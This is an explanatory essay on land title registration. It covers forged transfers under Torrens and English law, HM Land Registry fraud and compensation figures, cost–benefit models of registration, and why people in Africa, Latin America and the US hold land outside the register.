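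The court held that Wall had become the owner despite the void transfer. Chief Justice Barwick described the Torrens system as "a system of title by registration". The Breskvars could have recovered the land from Wall, because Petrie had acted fraudulently as his agent. But neither they nor Alban were on the register, and they lost to Alban because they had made the fraud possible by handing over a signed blank form. Teh notes that the court did not strictly need to choose between immediate and deferred indefeasibility, since fraud tainted Wall's title under either rule, but Barwick and another judge endorsed the immediate rule.

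Other places have kept or returned to the deferred rule. South Australia's 1886 Act made a certificate obtained by forgery void but protected later good-faith buyers. In Ontario, the Court of Appeal enforced a registered mortgage in 2005 despite an underlying forgery, then reversed its position two years later in *Lawrence v Wright*. An impostor had sold Susan Lawrence's house to an accomplice, who mortgaged it to a lender called Maple Trust. The court refused to enforce the mortgage because Maple Trust had dealt with the fraudster and, unlike Lawrence, had a chance to discover the fraud.

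The best argument for the deferred rule is that Bea and her lawyer can ask Frank for proof of identity, while Olive may not even know that a sale is taking place. Teh rightly objects that checking a seller's identity can be onerous and that the Torrens system was supposed to make transfers easier, but it is still far less work than reading through decades of deeds.

### The English compromise

In England too, Bea becomes the legal owner when she registers, but Olive can apply under Schedule 4 of the Land Registration Act 2002 to have the register corrected. She has to prove the forgery, often with a report from a handwriting expert. The registry normally notifies Bea and the bank, who have until noon on the fifteenth working day to respond. If Bea raises a serious objection and she and Olive cannot settle the matter, the case goes to a tribunal.

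Once Olive has proved her case, the registry must normally correct the register unless there are exceptional circumstances. But Schedule 4 protects a registered owner in possession. If Bea has moved in, or has let the house to a tenant, nobody can take it from her without her consent. She loses this protection if she caused or substantially contributed to the mistake through fraud or lack of proper care, or if leaving the register as it is would be unjust for some other reason.

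Schedule 8 governs indemnity for whichever of them loses the house, and the valuation date depends on who loses it. Suppose the house was worth £400,000 when Bea registered and £550,000 when Olive proves the forgery. If Olive gets it back, Bea's compensation for the house can be as much as £550,000, its value just before the correction. Olive's compensation for the house if Bea keeps it is capped at £400,000, its value when the registry made the mistake. Olive also receives simple interest at one percentage point above the Bank of England's base rate, which may or may not make up the difference.

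The *Swift 1st* case tested how these rules apply to a forged mortgage. In 2006 a fraudster mortgaged Mrs Rani's home in Ilford to GE Money for £32,000. A second forged mortgage, to Swift 1st, secured a loan of £64,500, of which Swift used £34,403 to pay off GE Money. Mrs Rani had not applied for either loan and received none of the money. When repayments were missed, Swift sued for possession of the house. It then accepted that the mortgages were forgeries and agreed to have its own removed from the register.

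Swift asked the registry for compensation, and the registry refused, relying on the *Chowood* decision. It argued that because Mrs Rani had been living in the house, her right to cancel the forged mortgage was an overriding interest. On that view, the mortgage had never been enforceable against her, so Swift lost nothing when it was cancelled.

The Court of Appeal accepted that her right could be an overriding interest but ruled for Swift. Schedule 8 requires the registry to treat someone who claims in good faith under a forged document as if the document had been genuine. Parliament first adopted such a rule in 1925, to reverse a decision that the innocent holder of a forged mortgage had suffered no loss. The court saw no sign that Parliament meant to exclude cases where the true owner occupied the property, though Lord Justice Patten admitted that he had not found the question easy. The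 registry had to pay Swift £90,658.99.

HM Land Registry later said that asking the occupier a simple question would have revealed the scam. A lender that expects the state to cover its loss has less reason to ask. The registry tries to restore that incentive by suing those who contributed to a fraud. It recovered £275,000 from the insurers of a law firm that had neglected its identity checks and sent the proceeds of a forged sale to an unknown bank account. Suing dishonest firms works less well, because their dishonesty can cancel their insurance.

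### Who gets Olive's house?

The table assumes that Bea was careful and had already registered when she mortgaged the house to the bank.

| Rule | Who gets the house? | Who gets money? | Who pays? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate indefeasibility | Bea, subject to the bank's mortgage | Olive | The assurance fund |
| Deferred indefeasibility | Olive, subject to the bank's mortgage | Olive, for the mortgage; in some places Bea, for the house | The assurance fund |
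| English rule, Bea in possession | Bea, subject to the bank's mortgage | Olive | HM Land Registry |
| English rule, Olive in possession | Olive | Bea | HM Land Registry |

Whoever pays can try to recover the money from Frank.

Under the deferred rule, the bank keeps its mortgage. It counts as the next good-faith party because it dealt with Bea, a real person who was on the register and signed the mortgage herself. Olive gets her house back, but with Bea's mortgage still on it. In England, if Olive was living in the house when Bea signed the mortgage, her right to correct the register can bind the bank as well as Bea. It is less clear whether the registry would then have to compensate the bank, as it did Swift, because Bea's signature was genuine.

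Under the immediate rule, Olive loses her home even though she hasn't signed or sold anything or made any mistake. Under the English rule, she also loses it if Bea has moved in. Olive receives money, but she may have wanted that particular house, and the money may not be enough to buy a similar one.

The usual defence is that Bea is innocent too, and only one of them can have the house. O'Connor's IPRA-CINDER article explains that most systems let the person who relied on the register keep the land and give the other one money. If buyers could lose their land because of a defect the register did not show, they would have to go back to investigating its history, which Torrens had designed the system to end. His story of the bishop's palace adds that buyers may have spent far more on the land than it was worth when the true owner lost it.

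This defence is convincing for someone like Walker, who bought from registered lenders and had no contact with the forger. It is weaker for Bea, who could have checked who Frank was. It is weakest for a lender such as Swift, which wanted its money back rather than the house. Paying Swift and leaving Mrs Rani's home free of the mortgage protected what each stood to lose.

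## How often do the two systems fail, and when is title registration worth its cost?

Few people in England and Wales receive compensation for a forged entry in the land register. In the year to March 2025, HM Land Registry paid four claims for fraud and forgery, at a total cost of £398,964. It received 4,429,092 applications to change the register that year and identified 86 of them as fraudulent.

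Figures like these are easy to misread because they measure different things. If an official types the wrong plot number into Olive's entry, that is a clerical error. If an official notices that Frank's transfer is a forgery and rejects it, the registry has detected a fraud. If nobody notices and Bea becomes the registered owner, the fraud has succeeded. The registry may then pay compensation years later, or never if nobody claims it. A registry can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a registry that never checked anything would detect no fraud, however much occurred.

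### Frauds stopped and frauds that succeeded

The 86 applications seem to be frauds that the registry stopped. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report 2023-24* reported 583 fraudulent registrations prevented since 2009, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025) reported 669, a difference of 86.

That works out at about one application in 51,500. The rate is probably higher among the applications a fraudster would target, because the 4.4 million include many routine changes that involve no sale or mortgage. The 86 is about twice the yearly average that the running total implies for 2009 to 2024. Fraudsters may have tried more often, or the registry may have caught more of them, but we can't tell which from the count.

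Catching a fraud sometimes depends on luck or on an attentive owner. HM Land Registry describes one case in which someone applied to transfer a bungalow for £360,000, well below the local average. The owners, who had signed up for a free email alert, visited the property and found new locks and a For Sale sign, and the registry cancelled the application. By March 2026 the alert service had just over 900,000 active accounts, while the register held more than 27 million titles. In another case, a call to the fraud line about a few suspicious addresses led investigators to 29 linked applications across London and the South East. The main offender received a ten-year prison sentence in April 2025.

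For the following year, HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports that the registry prevented 63 fraudulent registrations, apparently in that year alone, out of 4,615,622 applications. The property involved was worth about £60 million in both years.

The number of fraud claims the registry pays is the closest thing to a count of successful frauds. The registry paid four in 2024-25 and five in 2025-26. The five cost £932,886, including £580,183 for a single forged transfer.

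A fraud detection rate of about 96%, calculated from the 86 stopped applications and the four paid claims, would be unreliable. The payments mostly concern applications from earlier years, since a fraud can take a long time to discover and put right. Some claimants also receive nothing. In 2024-25 the registry closed seven fraud claims, valued at £1.67 million, without paying, which was more than the number it paid that year. Some owners will not yet know that they have lost their land. New fraud claims rose from six, valued at £1.4 million, in 2024-25 to nine, valued at £6.0 million, in 2025-26, so payments may well rise.

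Fraud payments have been much higher in the past. After the 2015-16 financial year, HM Land Registry reported that forgeries had cost it around £55 million over ten years, an average of £5.5 million a year and about six times what it paid for fraud in 2025-26. Its largest single payment was £8 million, in 2004, after one fraud. Since one case can cost more than several ordinary years, two years of low payments are weak evidence that fraud has become a smaller problem.

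### Clerical errors and compensation

HM Land Registry began measuring the "frequency and impact" of errors in new entries only in 2024-25. It aimed to reduce them by 5% that year and reported achieving 2%. The next year it had the same target and reported an 11.7% improvement.

These percentages measure relative change, not error rates. A 2% reduction could mean a fall from 100 errors to 98 or from 100,000 to 98,000. A measure that combines frequency with impact can also improve when errors become less serious, even if their number stays the same.

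The compensation figures show which mistakes cost money. The amounts below include claimants' legal and other costs.

| Reason for claim | Claims paid, 2024-25 | Amount | Claims paid, 2025-26 | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and forgery | 4 | £0.40m | 5 | £0.93m |
| Wrong or missing entries | 119 | £0.56m | 80 | £0.91m |
| Wrong extent of land | 62 | £0.44m | 77 | £0.36m |
| Lost documents, faulty copies, searches and other | 560 | £0.22m | 613 | £0.24m |

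Most of these claims have little to do with anyone losing land. In 2024-25 the registry paid 323 claims for errors in "filed extracts", which covered £638 in losses and £68,342 in costs. Ordinary mistakes in the entries and plans cost more than fraud in both years, though fraud gets most of the publicity.

In total, the registry paid £1,623,932 on 745 claims in 2024-25 and £2,441,709 on 775 claims in 2025-26, or 37p and 53p for each application it received. It recovered £399,185 in the first year and £112,192 in the second from people who had caused or contributed to the losses. The payment totals are for claims paid, which the annual reports break down by type. The financial reviews in the same reports give quite different totals, £6.0 million and £1.6 million, for sums "allocated" against claims.

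In 2015-16 it paid £8 million on 1,003 claims. There were only about 30% more claims than in 2025-26, but they cost more than three times as much in total. With roughly 25 million titles then on the register, that was 32p a title, compared with 9p in 2025-26.

Compensation is a tiny part of what title registration costs. The registry's operating expenditure in 2025-26 was £473.8 million, including £351.6 million for staff. The claims it paid were equal to about 0.5% of total operating expenditure. Some of the spending is for other services, such as searches and a register of local planning restrictions, but much of it pays people to check applications.

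Applicants bear costs too. The registry typically sends around 800,000 requests a year for missing or corrected information, and it estimates that these cost the property industry £17 million, about seven times as much as the compensation it paid in 2025-26. Some applications also take a long time. Half of the applications to change existing titles were complete within eight days, but at the end of March 2026, 587,000 were waiting, and the oldest in some categories had waited almost nine months. The law protects applicants' interests from the day the registry receives the application, so they seldom lose priority because of the delay, but it can hold up a later sale.

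### Why American losses are not comparable

American recording offices do not examine title, so they have no equivalent of the registry's 86 rejected applications. The nearest American figures are counts of forged deeds and claims paid by title insurers, neither of which measures the same thing as the English figures.

Forged deeds also do different damage in the two systems, because registering a forged deed transfers the land, at least until someone has the register corrected, while recording one does not. If a hundred forged deeds were recorded in a New York county, a hundred owners could have to pay lawyers to clear their titles, but none would permanently lose a house. If a hundred forged transfers were entered in the English register, some owners might lose their houses and get only compensation.

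Insurance claims leave out the losses of people without a policy. If Olive reclaims her house from Bea, who has no title insurance, no insurer records Bea's loss. In England, the state's guarantee covers every registered title, although the guarantee has exceptions.

Insurers also fix many title problems before a sale, and Arruñada compares this work to a registry's own checks. An insurer may pay few claims because the titles it insured were good or because it spent heavily on finding and fixing bad ones.

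The share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims is even less useful as a failure rate, because it depends on the price of the policy. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $5 million in claims pays out 5%. If it doubled its prices and nothing else changed, it would pay out 2.5%, even though the same number of titles failed.

A fair comparison would have to add up all the costs of each system. These are searches, title repairs, insurance premiums, lawsuits and the losses of uninsured people for recording, and fees, lawyers, delays and the losses that compensation doesn't cover for registration. The comparison would also have to allow for differences between the two countries in land prices, lawyers' fees and crime.

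### Cook County, 1897 to 1996

One way to avoid the last problem is to study a single place that had both systems. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, had both for almost a century. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed nearly all of the county's land records. From 1897, owners could either register their land under a Torrens system or continue to rely on recorded deeds.

In *A Question of Title*, Miceli, Munneke and colleagues (2008) used the county to test whether the choice of system affects property prices. They collected 2,363 sales of commercial and industrial property from 1986–87 and 1990–91. Only 206 of the properties (8.7%) were in the Torrens system.

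Comparing average prices would be misleading. The registered properties were about four miles further from the city centre and had smaller buildings on slightly larger plots. Their owners had also chosen to register, or had bought from someone who had. An owner with a doubtful title has more reason to register it, and the same doubts may lower the price. A simple comparison could then make registration seem to lower prices, when owners were using it to fix the problem that lowered them.

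The study tried to correct for this by first estimating how likely each property was to be registered, given its location, age, size, date of sale and whether more than five registered properties stood within a mile. It then estimated how the sale price depended on that likelihood, the property's other characteristics and a term meant to capture unobserved reasons for choosing one system.

Registration had a statistically significant effect on price, positive for commercial property and negative for industrial property. Registered properties of both kinds sold for more than the model predicted they would have under recording. Recorded industrial properties also sold for more than the model predicted they would have if registered, so industrial owners seemed to have chosen well. But the model predicted that recorded commercial properties would have sold for more if registered. Miceli and colleagues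 call this puzzling, since it implies that about nine in ten commercial owners were in the wrong system.

The size of the effects is a bigger problem. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates are +2.12 for commercial property and −2.37 for industrial property. Taken literally, they mean that going from no chance of registration to certainty would multiply the price of a shop or office by more than eight and cut the price of a factory by about 91%. No buyer would pay eight times as much for a better form of title. The estimates may be this large partly because the average predicted chance of registration was only 9%, so the sample has very little information about what happens near 100%.

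The study's own theory predicts something far smaller. Let R be the present value of a property's income, T the cost of transferring it in future, I the value of the building and θ the chance that someone else turns out to have a valid claim. The theory assumes fair insurance, with the rightful claimant getting the property under recording and money under registration. The property is then worth:

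- (1 − θ)(R − T) + θI under recording
- (R − T + θI) / (1 + θ) under registration

Suppose R is $500,000, the building is worth $400,000, transfers cost nothing and the chance of a claim is 1%. The property is worth $499,000 under recording and $499,009.90 under registration. The difference is less than ten dollars because the owner pays for insurance against a similar loss under both systems. If the chance of a claim is 10%, the difference is about $909. So in this model, even a slightly higher transfer cost makes registration a bad choice for someone with a sound title, and only owners with serious title problems should want it. In Cook County, transferring registered property did cost much more. The study attributes this to understaffing and bureaucracy in the Torrens office, citing a 1978 book by Blair Shick and Irving Plotkin.

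The correction for owners' choices may also be unreliable. It relies partly on the number of registered properties nearby, which strongly predicts whether a property is registered but does not appear in the price equation. This works only if registered neighbours do not themselves affect price. Miceli and colleagues suggest that registered properties cluster where a whole neighbourhood has title problems, and such problems could easily affect prices directly.

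The study is reasonable evidence that different owners benefited from different systems, but it does not provide a usable estimate of how much registration adds to a building's price.

### How a Torrens system fails

Illinois repealed its Torrens law in 1996. Complaints about slow and costly transfers in Cook County, by then nearly two decades old, probably contributed, since owners who found registration too much trouble could use recorded deeds like other owners. The expense of first registration had already discouraged owners in much of the United States from registering.

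The other common cause of failure was a lack of money to pay claims. Arruñada and Garoupa write that a system that gives the land to the registered owner and cash to the loser can survive only if it very rarely has to do so. They add that a substantial number of failures bankrupted Torrens registers in many American jurisdictions.

A small assurance fund can run out even when its fees are high enough on average. Suppose the owners of 500 properties worth $100,000 each have paid 0.1% of that value into a county's fund, so it holds $50,000. If each property has a one in 10,000 chance of a total loss each year, the expected cost is $5,000 a year, and the fund holds enough for ten years of expected losses. But the first forged transfer would cost $100,000, twice what the fund holds. After that, the promise of compensation would be worth very little, and so would a certificate of title that depends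 on it.

Voluntary registration can make this worse. If the owners most worried about their titles are the most likely to register, the fund covers titles that are riskier than the county average. A strict examination at first registration can remove many of those risks, but it also raises the cost of joining and keeps the fund small.

The English registry avoids this difficulty mainly through size and government money. It has millions of paying customers, and the Treasury funds changes in its provision for future claims because they are hard to predict. The £8 million payment in 2004 was an embarrassment for the registry, but a loss a hundredth of that size would have emptied a county fund with $50,000.

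### When is registration worth paying for?

Arruñada and Garoupa set out the choice as a comparison of risk and cost. An owner should prefer registration to recording if:

(θ₁ − θ₂) × V > Q − R

Here V is the value of the land, θ₁ is the expected loss under recording as a share of that value, and θ₂ is the smaller expected share lost under registration. Q is the cost of registering and R is the cost of recording. The expected loss includes the chance of losing the land, the extra cost of future sales, and the value of deals that never take place because buyers are unsure about the title. It isn't zero under registration, because a later mistake could still deprive an owner of the land.

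Suppose registration costs £600 more than recording and reduces the expected loss from 0.4% to 0.1% of the land's value. It is then worth its extra cost only on land worth more than £200,000. The owner of a £300,000 plot avoids £900 in expected losses and gains £300 overall, while the owner of a £30,000 plot avoids only £90 and is £510 worse off.

Owners can also use neither system and keep their deeds themselves. Suppose this costs nothing but carries an expected loss of 1%, while recording costs £200 and registration £800. The table shows each option's expected loss plus its fee for four plots.

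| Value of plot | Private papers | Recording | Registration | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £30,000 | £300 | £320 | £830 | Private papers |
| £60,000 | £600 | £440 | £860 | Recording |
| £150,000 | £1,500 | £800 | £950 | Recording |
| £300,000 | £3,000 | £1,400 | £1,100 | Registration |

A government normally has to choose one public system for everybody. If it chooses registration, the owner of the £60,000 plot will not pay £800 for it and will go back to private papers, which leaves that owner £160 worse off than under recording. The owner of the £150,000 plot will register and be £150 worse off, while the owner of the £300,000 plot will be £300 better off. With one plot of each kind, recording is better by £10 overall, but adding a second £300,000 plot makes registration better by £290.

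Which system is better depends on both how land values are distributed and how well each office does its job. Arruñada and Garoupa criticise earlier models, including work by Miceli, for ignoring owners who stay out of a system because it is expensive. They also suggest that rising land values could explain why England moved from private papers to registration, and why Scotland and parts of Canada moved from recording to registration.

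Title insurance tips the balance back towards recording, because owners of expensive land can buy extra protection while everyone else pays only the recording fee. Owners with secure titles are more willing to build, which favours registration, but owners whom high fees keep out of the register will build less. Similarly, buyers pay more for registered land because they have less reason to fear that the seller is hiding a problem, but they pay less for land left unregistered.

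The model also separates an owner's loss from society's loss. If a court gives Bea's house to Olive, Bea loses a house and Olive gains one. Society loses only what people spend on lawyers, searches and fraud, or on avoiding them. Suppose that is half of the owner's loss. Registering the £300,000 plot is then worth £900 to the owner but only £450 to society, which is less than the extra £600 it costs. The owner will still want to register, so Arruñada and Garoupa conclude that the government should charge more than the service costs to discourage such registrations. In the example, it would charge £1,200 extra instead of £600, and the break-even value would rise to £400,000.

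That conclusion depends on a house being worth the same to whoever ends up with it. This may be roughly true of an investment property, but it is much less convincing for a family home, where the person who loses it may suffer far more than the other gains. The model also allows for the opposite case, where disputes cost society more than they cost the owner. In that case, the government should subsidise registration.

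The percentages in these examples are invented and probably far too high for England. The registry paid £2.44 million in 2025-26, or about 27p for every £1 million of property on the register, but that figure covers only one year and leaves out uncompensated losses and the sales that would fall through if titles were less certain. Arruñada and Garoupa also assume for simplicity that all land carries the same percentage risk, though they note that valuable land is presumably at greater risk. The English evidence fits this, as the fraudulent applications stopped in 2024-25 involved property worth almost £700,000 each on average. If fraudsters prefer expensive property, its owners gain even more from registration than the formula suggests.

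An owner also doesn't pay the full cost of registration at every sale. The registry's fee income for 2025-26 averaged roughly £300 for each first registration and about £43 for each later update to an existing title, before lawyers' fees. If first registration costs £600 more than recording a deed, but each later sale is £150 cheaper because nobody has to search old deeds, the owners will together recover the extra cost after four sales. That would take 40 years for a plot sold every ten years, and might never happen for one that stays in the same family for a century.

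## Why do people hold land outside the register?

Only about 35% of the world's land has documented rights, meaning that an official register or land map records who owns, holds or may use it. About 55% has no such record, and the status of the remaining 10% is unclear. These figures come from *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), a survey by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the International Land Coalition and the French research body CIRAD.

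The 35% is a share of land area, so one national forest can add more to it than a million flats. It combines private land with documented public land and documented customary land, which communities hold under their own rules. Figures for people are less complete, with 63 countries having reported how many people hold legally recognised documents for land. Fewer than half the population hold them in 43 of those countries, and less than a tenth do in 14.

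None of these figures shows whether the records are right. If Olive dies and her daughter takes over the house without telling the registry, the house still counts as documented, although the named owner is dead. Some informal holdings are therefore on land that no register has ever covered, and others are on land that was registered once but has since changed hands privately. Outdated entries are harder to notice than missing ones because the register still shows an owner. A register of AI systems could go out of date in the same way.

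### Fees, delay and low value

A land title costs more than $1,000 in rural Madagascar or Ghana and close to $500 in Benin or Zambia, according to studies collected in Deininger and Goyal's World Bank paper *Land Institutions to Address New Challenges in Africa* (2023). A detailed survey of the plot often accounts for much of the cost. Deininger and Goyal think the survey is usually unnecessary, because a cheap map based on satellite images can show which plot an entry refers to. Between 2003 and 2005, elected local councils in Ethiopia gave more than six million households certificates that identified each plot by its neighbours, without a map, at a cost of less than $1 a plot.

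Taxes add to the cost of registering. Many governments charge stamp duty when land changes hands, and a buyer and seller can avoid it by not reporting the sale. Deininger and Goyal would replace stamp duty with a yearly tax on land, so that people would owe nothing extra for reporting a sale. But a yearly tax gives people who are not yet on the register a reason to stay off it.

The procedure can also take years. *Towards poverty alleviation in developing countries* reports that in the Kati area of Mali, a farmer with customary rights must first obtain a five-year concession from the state, put the land to productive use and pay 50,000 CFA francs per hectare each year before applying for a title. Someone with two hectares who waits the full five years will have paid 500,000 francs. A farmer may also lose several days' work travelling to a land office and back. Rwanda moved some services closer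 to villages and ran information campaigns. Ali, Deininger and Duponchel (2016) found in *Using administrative data to assess the impact and sustainability* that these measures reduced informal transfers but did not end them.

Owners of cheap land have the least reason to put up with any of this, as the earlier comparison of costs and risks suggests. In Rwanda in 2014/15, registered sales covered 5.6% of residential land in the capital, Kigali, but only 0.1% of farmland outside it. Part of the gap must be because farms are sold less often. Still, poverty alone does not make people indifferent to title. Deininger and Goyal cite a study in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, where residents of informal settlements were willing to pay about $200 for a full title rather than accept a much cheaper and weaker document.

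### Rights that do not fit the form

A typical registration form asks for one plot and its owner. In much of rural Africa, a chief gives families long-term rights to fields and manages pasture and forest for everyone. The amount of grazing may change with the rains. Herders from elsewhere may have a right to bring cattle through in a certain season or use a watering hole, and their animals may not survive without that access. If the form has no place for these rights, the herders depend on the goodwill of whoever gets the title.

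Towns have similar problems. In Nairobi's informal settlements, the owner of a building may not own the land under it, and a tenant may live there. *Contestation, negotiation, and experimentation* describes an alternative registration system that lists people as tenants, structure owners or landlords, based initially on how they use the space instead of which documents they have. The system can also record land that a community holds together. A register can therefore include more kinds of rights, but somebody has to keep all those entries up to date.

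Sometimes the law forbids what families do with their land. Rwanda's 2013 land law restricts the division of farmland, on the assumption that plots smaller than one hectare are unproductive. A farmer with one hectare and three children will probably divide the land among them anyway. LandLinks, a website on land policy, reports preliminary evidence that the restriction may lead farmers to divide their land informally rather than stop them from dividing it.

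### Trust in neighbours and fear of officials

Many people stay outside the register because their neighbours already accept that the land is theirs. A certificate adds little if everyone who might want the land knows whose it is. Research reviewed by Deininger and Goyal found that chiefs can often settle disputes quickly, fairly and without bribes. Customary rights are generally secure enough for farmers to plant trees, spread manure and leave fields to recover, all of which benefit them only later.

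In sub-Saharan Africa, communities hold 73% of the land under custom, but governments formally recognise only 1% of the region's land as customary, according to FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026). Yet 26% of adults there think they are likely to lose some or all of their land or housing within five years, only slightly more than the 23% worldwide. The global figure rose from 19% in 2020. The most common financial reasons for worry included difficulty paying rent, mortgages, property tax or utility bills, which registration would not solve.

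Local recognition works less well with strangers. Customary systems generally do not allow permanent sales to outsiders, whom a chief may have little reason to protect. Some West African chiefs invited migrants when labour was scarce, then discriminated against them when land ran short. Others have sold community land for their own benefit.

People may also have good reasons to avoid officials, because a government can use a register of who lives where to tax or evict them. In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied unused land in San Francisco Solano, south of Buenos Aires, and Argentina's military government tried several times to remove them. Reporting their addresses could have helped the government evict them. Fear is harder to measure than fees because people who avoid officials may also avoid survey interviewers.

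Other people are left off the register without choosing to be. When a family's land is first registered, it has to go in somebody's name, usually a man's, and this may weaken or end everyone else's claim. Of the countries that have reported on women's land rights, only a third require both spouses' names on land they own jointly, and in sub-Saharan Africa only a quarter do. In Benin, the government issued individual titles only to people who asked for them. Studies cited by Deininger and Goyal found that this brought no economic benefit, increased conflict and led people in more remote communities to suspect that the powerful were taking land. People who expect registration to weaken or end their claim have good reason to oppose it.

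### What happened after titling in Buenos Aires

Some of the squatters in San Francisco Solano eventually got titles, which makes it possible to see whether people keep their entries up to date. In 1984 the province passed a law to buy the land from its private owners and give it to the occupiers. Some owners accepted the government's price, while others went to court for more. As a result, some families received titles in 1989 or 1991, some in 1998 and some not at all, for reasons that had nothing to do with the families.

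Galiani and Schargrodsky (2016), in *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, used a survey of 368 randomly chosen plots from the areas where the government had offered titles. In late 2010, interviewers asked who really owned each plot and how that person had got it, and the researchers compared the answers with the official records. Ownership of 232 plots had not changed since titling. The other 136 had changed hands, usually within a family.

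| What happened | Plots | Legally completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner died | 72 | 10 |
| Couple divorced or separated | 23 | 6 |
| Other change within the family | 2 | 1 |
| Another family bought the plot | 33 | 13 |
| Another family occupied the plot | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 30 |

In practice, 106 plots, or 28.8% of the sample, no longer belonged to the person named on the register. Among plots that had changed hands, the figure was 77.9%. That share was similar for families with older and newer titles, which suggests that the register was failing when plots were transferred and would become steadily less accurate as more owners died or moved.

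People who acquired land through these transfers used utility bills, children's school records, receipts for building materials and signed witness statements to prove possession. A buyer might also get a private bill of sale, much as for a car.

The obvious explanation is cost. The average plot was worth about $11,700, and the average household earned about $440 a month. The legal process cost about $2,300 for an inheritance, $2,440 for a divorce and $3,184 for a purchase. The cost for a purchase was more than seven months of the average household's income. A local estate agent estimated that houses with titles sold for about 20% more than those without, or about $2,300 more on an average plot, so completing a purchase legally cost more than it added to the price. The estimate is rough, because few houses sold and those with titles were often in better condition.

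Galiani and Schargrodsky turn this into a simple model. Let v be the yearly benefit of living in a titled home, r the interest rate and c the one-off cost of making a transfer official. Without registration, the household gets only a share p of the benefit, because someone might challenge its claim. The share falls over time as witnesses move away and papers disappear. The household should register when:

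p = 1 − c / (v / r)

Suppose a titled home provides a benefit worth $1,000 a year, the interest rate is 10% and registration costs $2,000. The home is worth $1,000 / 0.1, or $10,000, and p is 0.8. The household waits until insecurity costs it $200 a year, because putting off the fee saves it that much in interest each year. In the model, everyone eventually registers unless the home changes hands again first. In practice, a second death or sale may well come first, leaving the next owner with two unregistered transfers to sort out.

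Waiting can do serious harm to the people involved. One woman in the neighbourhood, Griselda, lived on a plot still in the name of her dead mother-in-law. Her husband could not afford the inheritance process. The couple later separated because he was violent, but they could not afford a divorce, and they could not legally divide the plot or the proceeds of selling it. He moved into a room at the back and still sometimes hit her.

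### Peru and Rwanda

The Buenos Aires figures fit the cost explanation but do not prove it, because fees stayed high for everyone. Peru provides a better test because its government abolished a simplified registry for poor residents. Gutierrez and Molina (2016), in *Reverting to Informality*, used the closure as a natural experiment and found that it made people significantly less likely to register transactions, including changes of ownership. Deininger and Goyal report that the cheap registry had worked well and that the government closed it under pressure from notaries, who earn fees from property transactions.

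Many property transfers in Peru happen within a single building. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *To Have and To Hold* (2024) describes Amalia, a 71-year-old grandmother whose children spent the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars adding upper floors to her house. They own their apartments only by a verbal agreement with their parents. This arrangement may work well until the parents die or the children quarrel.

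Rwanda shows that land can revert to informality even after a cheap and thorough first registration. Between 2011 and 2013 it titled all 11.5 million of its plots for less than $6 each. In a 2011 World Bank survey, about 96% of respondents wanted a certificate and 69% said they would pay for one, but the most they would pay averaged 1,134 Rwandan francs a plot, roughly $2. The government then charged a flat fee for later transfers, which was trivial for a house in Kigali but high for a small field. Ali and colleagues found that informality remained high in rural areas. Their figure of 0.1% for farmland counts only registered sales, so it does not show what share of sales went unreported.

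Missing or idle officials do not seem to be the main reason. *Improving sustainability of land administration through decentralized service provision* (2016), a separate study by the same researchers, reports an April 2016 survey of all of Rwanda's local land managers. The survey suggested that the managers were fully functional and in close contact with the district land offices, although more training and some office equipment, such as locking cabinets, could help them do better.

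### Kenya's registers

Kenya began registering individual farms on a large scale in the 1950s, under British rule, and continued after independence. Officials usually entered one man as the owner of land that his relatives regarded as partly theirs. When he died, his sons often divided the farm and left his name on the register. Sales of farmland also needed the consent of a local board, so some people bought and sold land privately without it. The register gradually went out of date. Deininger and Goyal cite a 1994 comparison of Kenya and Tanzania by Thomas Pinckney and Peter Kimuyu as part of the evidence that high registration costs have undermined titling programmes.

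The original entries caused trouble too. Kenya's Registered Land Act of 1963 let courts correct entries obtained by fraud or mistake, except first registrations, because it aimed to settle ownership permanently. A brother who was working in Nairobi when officials visited the family farm could therefore lose his share to the brother who had stayed at home. Kenyan judges disagreed about whether such relatives kept any customary rights. People who did not trust the entry could ignore it and keep farming as before, which made the register still less accurate.

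### Heirs' property in the United States

American families also leave land in the names of dead relatives. If a homeowner dies without a will, state law divides the house among the surviving relatives. They become its owners even if they don go through probate, the court process for settling a dead person's affairs. Many never do, so the last recorded deed still names the person who died. Lawyers call land held this way heirs' property, and it is especially common among Black families in the rural South.

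Suppose Ruth leaves a farm to her three children in equal shares, and one of them dies leaving four children of his own. Each grandchild now owns a twelfth. After another generation there may be dozens of owners, some of whom have never met. Nobody can sell or mortgage the whole farm without the others. But any one of them can usually ask a court to divide or sell it, and developers have bought small shares to force a sale. Many states now let the remaining heirs buy the developer's share first.

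In Philadelphia people call the problem a "tangled title". The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research organisation, counted more than 10,000 tangled titles in the city in 2021, on homes worth over $1.1 billion in total. The residents may own all or part of the house and pay every bill, but they can have trouble getting a mortgage, insurance or a repair grant because the deed names somebody else. As with Griselda, the missing paperwork causes them problems only when they need it.

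### How England made buyers register

Voluntary registration seldom covers a whole country. Trinidad and Tobago introduced a Torrens system in 1889 and let owners of land under deed recording choose whether to join. By one estimate, they moved as few as 3,000 plots into the new system in about a century. *The Relative Efficacy of Deed and Title Registration Procedures* (Griffith-Charles, 2007) explains that the official checks were slow and expensive, and that easier sales mattered only to owners who expected to sell or mortgage the same plot several times. Most applicants wanted to fix a faulty title or defend one against an occupier. The country had roughly 500,000 plots, with about 250,000 under deed recording and 50,000 under the title system. If those estimates are right, about 200,000 plots were in neither.

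England's first land register, which opened in 1862, was voluntary too and attracted few owners. In 1897 Parliament allowed for compulsory registration when land was sold, beginning with London. Governments extended the rule area by area until it covered all of England and Wales in December 1990. Since 1998, owners have also had to register land when they receive it as a gift or inheritance, or when they take out a first mortgage on it. The 2002 Act extended the requirement to new leases of more than seven years.

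The new owner normally has two months to apply for registration. If a buyer misses the deadline, legal ownership goes back to the seller, who holds the land on trust for the buyer. A first mortgage that isn't registered in time takes effect only as a contract to grant one. The registry does not need inspectors to enforce this, because buyers want what they have paid for and lenders will not risk weak security. A sale is also a convenient time to register, because a lawyer already has the old deeds and the extra fee is easier to bear when the buyer has already raised a large sum.

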